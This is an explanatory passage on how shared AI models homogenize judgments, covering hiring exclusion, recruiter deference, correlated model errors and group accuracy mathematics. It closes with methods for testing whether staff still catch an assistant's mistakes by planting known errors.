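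Kim and colleagues then used the résumé ratings to simulate a labor market in which every firm has the same opening and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all 20 used one language model, they would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, so using different models helped a great deal but still excluded far more people than independent choices would. Some of those excluded may have been wrong for the job, and 20% of 60 résumés is only 12.

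In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied which job applicants language models exclude. They tested ten open models from ten developers, both as raw text predictors and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a predictor into an assistant. They gave each model a job vacancy and two candidate profiles and had it choose one candidate for an interview. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age, and repeated each choice 20 times. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate in more than half of the trials.

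If the models had chosen independently with even odds, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' choices by 0.38 once differences due to race, gender and age were averaged out, but raised the correlation between their demographic biases by only 0.09. Measures of how well a candidate's skills, job titles and degree matched the vacancy also explained more of the models' choices after post-training, a change an employer would usually welcome.

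The exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, and age accounted for most of the difference. The rate averaged 20.1% for candidates over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favorable to older candidates. An older applicant who faces discrimination from one employer can apply to others, but if most models share the bias, the applicant would face it there too.

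These rates don't predict how many people would fail everywhere in a real market. All ten models compared the candidate with the same rival, so someone slightly weaker than that rival could lose all ten comparisons. Real employers would be choosing among different applicants. The profiles were also short summaries rather than full résumés. The difference between age groups is stronger evidence than the overall rate, because the researchers changed only the graduation year. But a model might have rated the older candidate lower because the same experience looks thin for someone who graduated so long ago.

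### Recruiters who see a recommendation

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools didn't reject applicants without human review. If recruiters judged applicants for themselves, some of the agreement between the tools wouldn't carry over into the final decisions.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 Americans recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The first round had no recommendations. In later rounds participants saw simulated AI recommendations,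 some of them neutral and others biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked such résumés. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations that favored white candidates | Chance that a participant favored white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favored white candidates | 74% | 75% |
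| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favored other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices followed the recommendations in both directions, which also narrows the range of judgments. Without recommendations, two randomly chosen participants would favor the same group about half the time. When the recommendations included only white candidates, they would agree about 83% of the time. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted toward them in some conditions, and previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

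The design probably exaggerates how much recruiters defer. Because the four qualified candidates were equally strong, participants could use the recommendation as a tiebreaker without passing over a better candidate. Real recruiters see larger differences between candidates and may have to work with the person they choose. Many participants were also not reading closely. The researchers discarded 15% of the trials because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whose résumé was for a different occupation. The experiment is good evidence that human review fails to correct a bias when candidates are otherwise hard to tell apart, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the tool ranks a strong applicant last.

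Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on this experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the process don't go far enough. To test whether its recruiters add a separate opinion, an employer can collect their unaided judgments of a sample of applicants.

### When applicants use AI too

Employers can also make more similar decisions because the applications have changed. A cover letter that addressed the details of a job used to show that the applicant had read the advertisement and made an effort. Economists call this a *signal*, a visible sign of a quality the employer can't see directly. An assistant can tailor a letter in seconds, so sending this signal now takes little effort.

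*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies AI-written cover letters on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short remote jobs. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter from the job description. The data cover 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. The paper measures how tailored each letter is by how closely its important words match those in the job post.

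In a difference-in-differences comparison of workers with and without the button, access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the button raised it by 1.3. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most, so the tool narrowed the gap between strong and weak letter writers. The link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting the worker to talk) then fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared.

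The overall spread of tailoring probably rose, however. Its standard deviation was 0.135 before the launch, and the published figures for the whole period imply roughly 0.17 afterward. Workers used the button for only 17% of bids, so the market had a mix of highly tailored and generic letters, much like a team in which only some adjusters have the assistant. The letters still varied, but they no longer showed which workers had made an effort, a change that a measure of the letters' similarity could have missed.

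The 52% comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, with no separate market as a control. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, and employers were reading about AI-written applications in the news, so the button may not have caused all of the change. The link to callbacks also weakened for letters written without the button, by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Either employers trusted all letters less, or applicants wrote some of the other letters with ChatGPT.

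Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews and which are harder to fake. The link between these scores and callbacks grew by 22%. This could bring back systemic rejection, because every employer on the site sees the same score and the site uses it to rank bids. If all employers rely on it more, a capable newcomer with no reviews will do worse with every one of them, even if none uses AI to screen. Cui and colleagues mention the risk to newcomers but don't measure how many are rejected everywhere.

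### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without work?

The total number of people hired on Freelancer.com did not change detectably. This fits Hedden and Raghavan's main argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the worry about systemic rejection is mostly mistaken.

An applicant rejected by one employer may be hired by the next, even if both rank everyone identically. For example, two employers might have one job each and use the same algorithm, which ranks three applicants in the order Ana, Ben, Cal. The first employer hires Ana. The second would also have preferred Ana, but she is no longer available, so it hires Ben, whom the first employer passed over. Cal has no job. If the second employer used a different algorithm that ranked Cal above Ben, it would hire Cal, and Ben would have no job. One person is unemployed in both cases because there are three people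 and two jobs.

On this view, the studies of exclusion use the wrong measure, the number of people whom no employer accepts. They assume that each employer accepts everyone above a fixed score or interviews a fixed share of applicants. When employers use different algorithms, more people pass at least one screen, but there are no more jobs for them. Hedden and Raghavan see little value in being considered by a human recruiter who then hires someone else.

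A shared ranking can benefit the people who get hired, since all the employers want the same applicants and those applicants can choose among them. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants for 30 jobs, the people who found work got employers they liked better when all firms used one language model. Sending out many applications also mattered less, which favors people who lack the time to apply everywhere. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

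A shared algorithm could, in principle, average the assessments that many separate algorithms would have made. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 applicants whose true quality the employers could only estimate. Employers that shared such an average hired the best people, those with separate estimates did almost as well, and those that shared a single estimate did worst. There is also some evidence that a new tool can improve on what it replaces. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés.

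The argument shows that monoculture need not raise unemployment, but it doesn't establish who is unemployed or for how long. Suppose there are 100 people and 90 jobs, and everyone reapplies each year for ten years. If a shared ranking never changes, the same ten people are out of work for all ten years. If the bottom ten places change at random every year, each person is out of work for one year on average. Total unemployment is the same in both cases, but ten years without a job harms a person far more than one year does.

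Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that a set of different algorithms can also reject the same people every year. The first point may not hold in practice. The pymetrics records show that its models measured traits that change slowly, if at all, and that the results were kept for 330 days, which is longer than many people can afford to look for work. Applicants who haven't had a job recently also have no recent performance for an algorithm to respond to.

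The best objection to monoculture builds on this last point, and Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider it perhaps the most compelling. An employer finds out how good someone is by hiring them. If every employer uses the same score and it is too low for some applicant, nobody hires that applicant or discovers the mistake. Employers with separate sources of information will sometimes hire people others have rejected. In another simulation, Hedden and Raghavan had 1,000 decision-makers choose in turn between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one that had done better so far. The decision-makers failed to identify the better option more often when they all saw the same record than when they were split into groups with separate records.

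A shared algorithm could avoid this by deliberately trying candidates whose prospects are uncertain, but each employer would rather have another take that risk. The averaged algorithm has a similar problem, because somebody has to keep paying for the separate assessments it combines. The insurer can't identify mistaken rejections from its hiring records, since they contain no job performance for the people it turned away. To estimate how often its screening tool's rejections are mistaken, it would have to interview a random sample of rejected applicants without telling the interviewers whom the tool had rejected.

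## When narrower judgments make a group less accurate

A group can become less accurate while most of its members become more accurate. In the earlier example, five adjusters valued a flooded kitchen at 80, 90, 105, 120 and 125, in hundreds of dollars. After reading the assistant's suggestion of 111, they changed their figures to 106, 108, 110, 112 and 114. If the repair turns out to cost 100, four of the five moved closer to the true cost, but their average moved further away, from 104 to 110.

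If one adjuster decides each claim, the customer receives one of the five figures, and a typical figure is now more accurate. But if the company averages all five, as it might for a very large claim, the result is now less accurate.

### The error of a group and the errors of its members

Let $T$ be the true cost, $x_i$ one adjuster's figure and $\bar{x}$ the average of all $n$ figures. Each adjuster's error has two parts:

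$$x_i-T=(x_i-\bar{x})+(\bar{x}-T)$$

Now square both sides and average over the adjusters. The cross term, $2(x_i-\bar{x})(\bar{x}-T)$, averages to zero because distances from an average always cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

$$(\bar{x}-T)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-T)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the judgments. Researchers call this Page's *diversity prediction theorem*. For the kitchen, it gives:

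| | Average individual squared error | Variance of the judgments | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 310 | 294 | 16 |
| After the assistant | 108 | 8 | 100 |

The assistant cut the average individual error by about two thirds, but afterward all the adjusters' estimates were too high. Before, some had been too high and others too low, so their errors had largely canceled out.

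The theorem guarantees only that a group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, according to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020). It doesn't prove that more variety makes a group more accurate, though *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that some people read it that way. If every unaided figure were twice as far from 104, the variance would quadruple, but the average individual squared error would rise by the same amount, and the group's squared error would still be 16. More generally, *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that changing the variety usually changes the individual errors too, so the group could become more or less accurate.

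If a group averages its judgments, an assistant makes the group less accurate when it pulls the average away from the truth, not when it only narrows the spread.

### The case for less noise

This equation can be rearranged into the formula Kahneman gave Nesterak, which has bias squared plus noise squared on one side. For the kitchen claim, that sum was 16 + 294 before the assistant and 100 + 8 afterward. Noise adds to the error of individuals, but a group removes it by averaging their judgments.

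If one adjuster decides each claim, the adjusters' estimates are never averaged. A customer who receives $8,000 for a $10,000 repair doesn't benefit when another customer receives $12,500. Kahneman argues, in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), that noise and bias are independent sources of error, so reducing either one improves accuracy. On this view, the assistant was worth buying. With so little noise left, the bias would have had to grow from 4 to more than 17 before the average squared error exceeded its original level.

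Less noise is also fairer to customers, and the assistant may reduce bias as well. If the repair had cost 115, the adjusters' average would have moved from 11 below the actual cost to 5 below it, and both the individuals and the group would have been more accurate.

Whether the assistant improves accuracy therefore depends on the true repair cost as well as the spread. With these ten figures, the assistant reduces the average individual error if the repair costs more than about 83, but it reduces the group's error only if the repair costs more than 107. Between those two costs, it helps a company that relies on a single adjuster's estimate and harms one that averages its adjusters' estimates.

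Even when adjusters work alone, less noise may not help the insurer, because their payments add up in its accounts. Suppose one adjuster decides each of 1,000 claims like the kitchen claim. Without the assistant, the insurer overpays by about $400,000 in total, give or take $54,000. With the assistant, it overpays by about $1 million, give or take $9,000. Customers get more consistent payments, but the company loses more money because bias accumulates across claims, while noise mostly cancels out.

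### How many independent opinions a group has

Over many cases, the benefit of pooling judgments depends on how far the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The error of the average of $n$ judges then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

With $m$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of independent judgments*:

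$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five judges count as 3.6 independent judges when their correlation $r$ is 0.1, and as 1.7 when it is 0.5. Hiring more judges doesn't help much, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.5, a department of any size counts as fewer than two independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

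People's errors are correlated even without AI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Five forecasters would then be equivalent to 3.6 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, and to 2.3 at 0.3.

The anchoring model shows what an assistant adds. Suppose the adjusters' unaided errors are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 17, while the assistant's errors have a standard deviation of 10 across claims. The assistant is then better than any single adjuster but worse than the average of five. Everyone sees the same suggestion, so averaging can't reduce its error. The average squared errors depend on the weight that adjusters give the suggestion:

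| Weight on the suggestion | Error of one adjuster | Error of the average of five | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 | 58 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 37 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 66 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

A weight of 0.4 makes the five adjusters less independent but still improves their average, because the suggestion contains useful information. The effective number measures how much a group gains from averaging, so a group with a low number can still be accurate. A weight of 0.8, about what the adjusters gave the suggestion for the kitchen, is excellent for someone who decides alone but makes the average of five less accurate than it was without the assistant.

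The best weight to give the assistant's estimate is about 0.74 for an adjuster who decides alone and 0.37 for one whose figure goes into an average of five. An adjuster who has learned to rely on the assistant sensibly in everyday claims will rely on it too much on a panel.

A better assistant would change these results. If its errors had a standard deviation of 5, even a weight of 0.8 would cut the error of the average from 58 to 18. The results also depend on the assumption that adjusters start with unrelated errors. If they already share many mistakes, the assistant has less independence to remove.

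### What people know that the assistant doesn't

Researchers identified this problem before ChatGPT existed. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) combined a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. People who received advice from an AI became more accurate, but their choices became more similar and they lost some of their *unique human knowledge*, meaning knowledge that people have and the AI lacks. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalizing the advice worked well for both individuals and simulated groups.

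Suppose an assistant is wrong on 20 of 100 claims, and an adjuster working alone would get 10 of those 20 right. If the adjuster defers to the assistant on 8 of those 10 but avoids 15 mistakes on other claims, the adjuster gets seven more claims right overall. But the company has lost most of the opinions that could have corrected the assistant.

It is less clear whether this is happening in real groups. Spiro looked for it on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts of events into a weighted median. Using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro tested whether the combined forecast had moved, by February 2023 or soon after, toward the predictions of three later language models. After adjusting for movement toward the actual outcome, Spiro found that the forecasts had closed about 2% of the gap with the models (95% confidence interval −3% to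 7%).

This test is weak because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and it compares forecasts from just before and just after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have relied on it heavily. A median also barely moves if only a minority of forecasters copy a chatbot. Spiro found no fall in the variance of the forecasts either, but that variance was measured across the site's combined forecasts on different questions, so it can't show whether people forecasting the same event disagreed less.

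The forecasters could have lost accuracy by following the AI models. On 568 questions, their combined forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old, and a newer one might be worth following more closely.

People can also misuse good advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an adjuster inspects a roof and values the damage at 100, while the builder's estimate is 130. The adjuster weights them equally and arrives at 115. An assistant that has read only the builder's estimate also suggests 130. If the adjuster treats this as a new opinion and averages again, the result is 122.5, and the weight of the builder's estimate rises from one half to three quarters. Every adjuster who does this moves toward the builder's figure.

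In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use the term *correlation neglect* for counting evidence twice when the person and the AI share it. In their model, advice helps if the new information in it improves the decision more than misusing the advice harms it. If the AI and the person rely on mostly different evidence, the person benefits even when they count the shared part twice. With a moderate overlap, advice makes the person less accurate unless the AI is sufficiently capable. With a large overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. The model covers a single decision-maker, but in a group the double counting would push everyone in the same direction.

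### Keeping the two judgments separate

A company can avoid some of these problems by getting the AI's opinion without showing it to the adjuster. In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, the company accepts their answer, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The result is always the majority verdict of two people and the AI, but the second person doesn't have to judge every case.

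*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets. The datasets contained more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27.

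However, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was wrong. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, and more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree's overall advantage would disappear with an AI that was right in about 53% of cases.

Cases of disagreement explain both results:

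| The AI disagreed with the first person and was | Share of all cases | Correct final answers with AI advice | Correct final answers by the tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. This lowered their accuracy overall, because the AI was right in most disagreements. The tiebreaker, who had no earlier answer to defend, chose the AI's answer more often.

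The tiebreakers' 47% also shows that separate judgments can contain the same mistakes. The AI couldn't have influenced them, but they still chose its wrong answer about half the time, probably because the same cases are hard for people and AI. The tree's advantage came from making better use of the AI's correct answers. An organization that mainly wants to catch the assistant's mistakes can't assume that separate judgments will be enough.

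Berger and colleagues assembled the tree's results from judgments that people had made alone, rather than having people follow the tree, so the tiebreakers didn't know there was a disagreement. The tree also needed a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, while the people with AI advice worked alone, so some of its advantage may come from the extra person. A fairer test would give both methods a second person. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), compared the tree with majority votes in six datasets and found improvements of up to 10 points at 28% to 44% lower cost.

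The tree also requires people who can do the task. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time without help. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree did worse than the advice in three of seven comparisons. The AI was right on 87% of the reviews, and the people breaking ties did hardly better than chance.

Other studies suggest that people have trouble telling good AI advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), changing how the AI presented its advice altered how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished right from wrong advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, and when people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding it at random would introduce three errors for every one corrected.

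People and AI make partly different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average. But people often knew the answer when the AI was wrong, and combining people with AI improved accuracy further. A company keeps this benefit only if its staff still form opinions that differ from the assistant's.

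### Advice from several assistants

Consulting several models restores less independence than one might expect because different models often make the same mistakes, as in the multiple-choice tests described earlier. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%.

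Agreement among these models was also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found correlated errors on another task, in which ten models judged which of two AI answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten models equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

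Spiro reports a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three models. At that correlation, the three would count as 1.2 independent forecasters, but the method probably exaggerates the overlap. Spiro defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcome, which is the same for both. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters come from other research, so comparing them with Spiro's figure may not be fair.

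In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how advice from several AIs affects people's judgments. The 348 participants predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. In the main experiment, 260 of them gave their own answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

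Three AIs were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dates rose from 64% to 68%. For reoffending, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

People were much less likely to resist bad advice when all three AIs agreed. Those who had correctly predicted an income kept their answer 60% of the time when two of the AIs were wrong, but only 21% of the time when all three were. The figures were 75% and 42% for reoffending, and 65% and 32% for dating. With five AIs, people's accuracy improved after advice that was split four to one, but not after advice that was split three to two.

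The AIs' disagreements arose naturally instead of being randomly assigned, so cases with a dissenting AI may have differed in other ways. Unanimous advice also corrected people more often. On incomes, people switched from a wrong answer to the AIs' correct one 90% of the time when the AIs were unanimous, compared with 46% when they were split. Visible disagreement therefore helps people keep correct answers but also makes them keep more wrong ones.

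How much a split among advisers should reduce someone's trust in the majority depends on how accurate the advisers are and how close the vote is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates what would happen if the advisers were independent. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, even though at least two advisers take each side in about 61% of cases. Someone who distrusted every such split would often ignore excellent advice. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall but in only 84.5% of cases with a vote of eight to six, so it would be reasonable to trust that vote less.

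If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they will be right in about 93% of the cases where they all agree. But if they share errors, they can all be wrong much more often, and users can't tell from the votes alone whether they do. A company that gives its adjusters advice from three assistants should measure how often all three are wrong on claims with known answers.

Letting AI models discuss a question doesn't necessarily help either. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) had three models answer 200 medical questions, discuss them and answer again. After the discussion, the models were more alike, but the model that had been best was less accurate. It was right on 82.5% of the questions before the discussion, and all three were right on between 78% and 80% afterward.

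Discussion improved the answers of medical students in groups of three, and of students paired with a language model. Sheffer and colleagues argue that discussion helps when one participant tends to be right where another is unsure. People who doubt their own answer know to listen to someone else, so this kind of variety is more useful than disagreement between two people who are both certain. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups answered different questions under different rules, and the students paired with a model chose which questions to discuss.

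### What may happen over years

An assistant could improve this year's decisions but make it harder to discover better ones later. No experiment has followed an organization long enough to test this, so the evidence comes from simulations, some of them much older than today's AI.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organization of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. The organization has a "code", a set of official beliefs such as those in an insurer's handbook. In each round, people whose beliefs differ from the code's have some probability of adopting the code's beliefs, and the code shifts toward the beliefs of people who are more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, even where it is wrong.

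In March's simulations, the organization ended up with more accurate beliefs when people adopted the code's beliefs slowly. Suppose the code contains a mistake and 17 people hold the correct belief. If each of them has a 90% chance per round of adopting the code's belief, probably nobody will be left to correct it after two rounds. If the chance is 10%, about 14 will still disagree. Fast learners benefit at first, because the code is more accurate than the average person. But the code can improve only by learning from people who differ from it. The results were best by far when the code learned quickly and people learned slowly.

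An assistant that the insurer regularly retrains on its best adjusters' decisions would resemble this code. A standard commercial assistant resembles it less, because it brings in knowledge from outside the company and may learn nothing from the company's adjusters. The simulation also assumes that the code can identify people who are more accurate than it is. An insurer could identify such adjusters only from claims whose true cost it eventually learns. People in the simulation never observe the facts for themselves, whereas an adjuster can see that a roof cost more to repair than the assistant predicted.

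Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, study the same tension among companies. They simulate 100 firms that each make 48 yes-or-no decisions over 400 rounds. The value of one decision depends on others, so a practice that works for one firm may not suit another. Firms first try changing one decision at a time and learn from other firms only when no single change helps.

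The model's measure of diversity fell by 0.140 when firms copied the best competitor they could see, but by only 0.060 when they chose from a shared catalogue of practices and first checked which ones suited them. These two arrangements differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show whether the catalogue or the checking preserved the variety. When every firm had to adopt the most popular practice, performance fell.

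Halfway through the simulation, Almirall and Tucci changed which decisions worked well. This helped industries whose firms had become alike, because they had run out of improvements to find and the change created new ones. It hurt diverse industries, whose shared practices lost some of their value. The diverse industries still found better solutions, even when they went through a complete change and the uniform ones went through none. After a complete change, the shared practices were much less useful, but fewer than one in twelve lost support. An insurer could have a similar problem if a new roofing material made the assistant's usual advice outdated and everyone kept following it.

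These simulations show how short-term improvement can lead to long-term loss, but their numbers don't predict what will happen in a real company. The simulated firms and employees follow simple rules that the researchers chose, and neither model includes an AI assistant. Almirall and Tucci write that generative AI "illustrates, but does not test" their argument. To test it, an organization would have to track whether its staff still find better methods after years of using an assistant, and compare them with similar staff who don't use one.

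## Testing whether people still catch the assistant's mistakes

An insurer could measure the spread of its adjusters' figures every quarter and still not know whether any adjuster would notice a bad suggestion from the assistant. *Oversight capacity* is the chance that people notice, challenge and reverse a wrong output from the assistant.

How often staff agree with the assistant is easy to record but a poor measure of their ability to catch its mistakes. Suppose the assistant is right on 95 of 100 insurance claims. One adjuster checks every suggestion, catches four of the five mistakes and agrees on 96 claims. A second never checks and agrees on all 100. A third rejects four suggestions at random, so also agrees on 96 but usually catches none of the mistakes. The company can't tell the first adjuster from the third by their agreement rates, and the second's rate is only four percentage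 points higher.

A mistake can also go uncorrected after someone notices it. If adjusters notice 80% of wrong outputs, object to 75% of those they notice, and get 90% of their objections accepted, the company reverses only 54% of the wrong outputs. Training people to check more carefully won't help much if they notice problems but don't want to challenge a system their manager likes.

Visible effort and confidence are also poor guides to whether people catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

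### Planting known errors in routine work

A company can directly measure how well people catch the assistant's mistakes by giving them outputs it knows are wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, which an insurer could adapt. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces a single error, and compares people who just do the task with people told to look for mistakes.

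For example, the insurer could take a closed claim for a roof whose repair cost it now knows. It keeps one correct summary from the assistant and makes a second in which the roof measures 2,100 square feet instead of 1,200. It then gives each version to a random half of the adjusters. The correct version is essential because it reveals adjusters who catch the planted errors only by rejecting every summary. If adjusters who are told to look for mistakes catch 90% of the errors and the others catch 50%, adjusters are able to find many errors that they normally miss.

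Swapped digits may be easier to spot than the mistakes an assistant actually makes. The company should reuse real mistakes where it can, such as an underestimate discovered when the customer appealed, or a summary that left out the date on an invoice. It should record whether the adjuster opened the original documents, raised an objection and changed the payment, and whether a supervisor let the change stand. A short interview soon afterward can identify people who noticed the error but kept quiet.

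The results should include separate rejection rates for wrong and right outputs. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses another measure, *false trust*, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many errors the test contains. If staff reject 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, their false trust is 30% when half of the outputs are wrong, but 4.5% when a tenth are.

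### How many errors to plant

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 55% between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.55\times0.45)}{(0.70-0.55)^2}\approx 160$$

decisions on planted errors in each group, if the decisions are independent. They won't be, because some adjusters are more careful than others. If each adjuster sees four errors, and two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number rises by 60% to about 255, or 64 adjusters per group. Giving each adjuster twelve errors reduces the number of adjusters only to 43. The errors also need to be varied, since a test that repeats a single mistake would only show whether people catch that one.

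### When staff expect the tests

People look harder when they know that errors are coming, which makes the test less realistic but may also be useful in itself. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable AI becomes, the harder and costlier it is to motivate people to oversee it. Suppose a careful check takes $5 worth of an adjuster's effort and catches 70% of mistakes, and the company pays a bonus for each mistake caught. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a bonus of about $71 makes checking worthwhile. If only 1% are wrong, the bonus has to be about $714. Planting errors until 3% of outputs are wrong would bring it down to about $238.

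A catch rate measured during frequent tests is therefore probably higher than the rate in an ordinary month. The company can plant errors rarely and at random times, and compare how often people catch their first planted error with how often they catch later ones. It can also estimate the catch rate on the assistant's own mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the AI. Suppose staff rightly rejected 150 of 10,000 suggestions and accepted the other 9,850. Auditors who haven't seen the assistant's output rework 500 of the accepted ones and find five mistakes. At that rate, staff missed about 98 mistakes in total and caught around 60%. The estimate is rough, because finding five mistakes in 500 is compatible with a catch rate from 40% to 82%. But if staff catch 85% of planted errors and only 60% of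 natural ones, the planted errors are too easy or too predictable.

### The ethics of planting errors

A planted error must not cost a customer money or lead anyone to accuse a real person of fraud. Using closed or invented claims avoids most of this risk, and the payment system can block payment on the test files. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the errors and make sure none of them ends up in data used to retrain the assistant. If a mistake could do harm before anyone stopped it, as with a drug dose, the test should be run in a simulation.

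Staff deserve to know that tests take place, but not when. Individual results shouldn't affect their pay or jobs, partly because frightened adjusters would reject good suggestions to be safe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise recommends that employees be able to override the AI without harming their careers.

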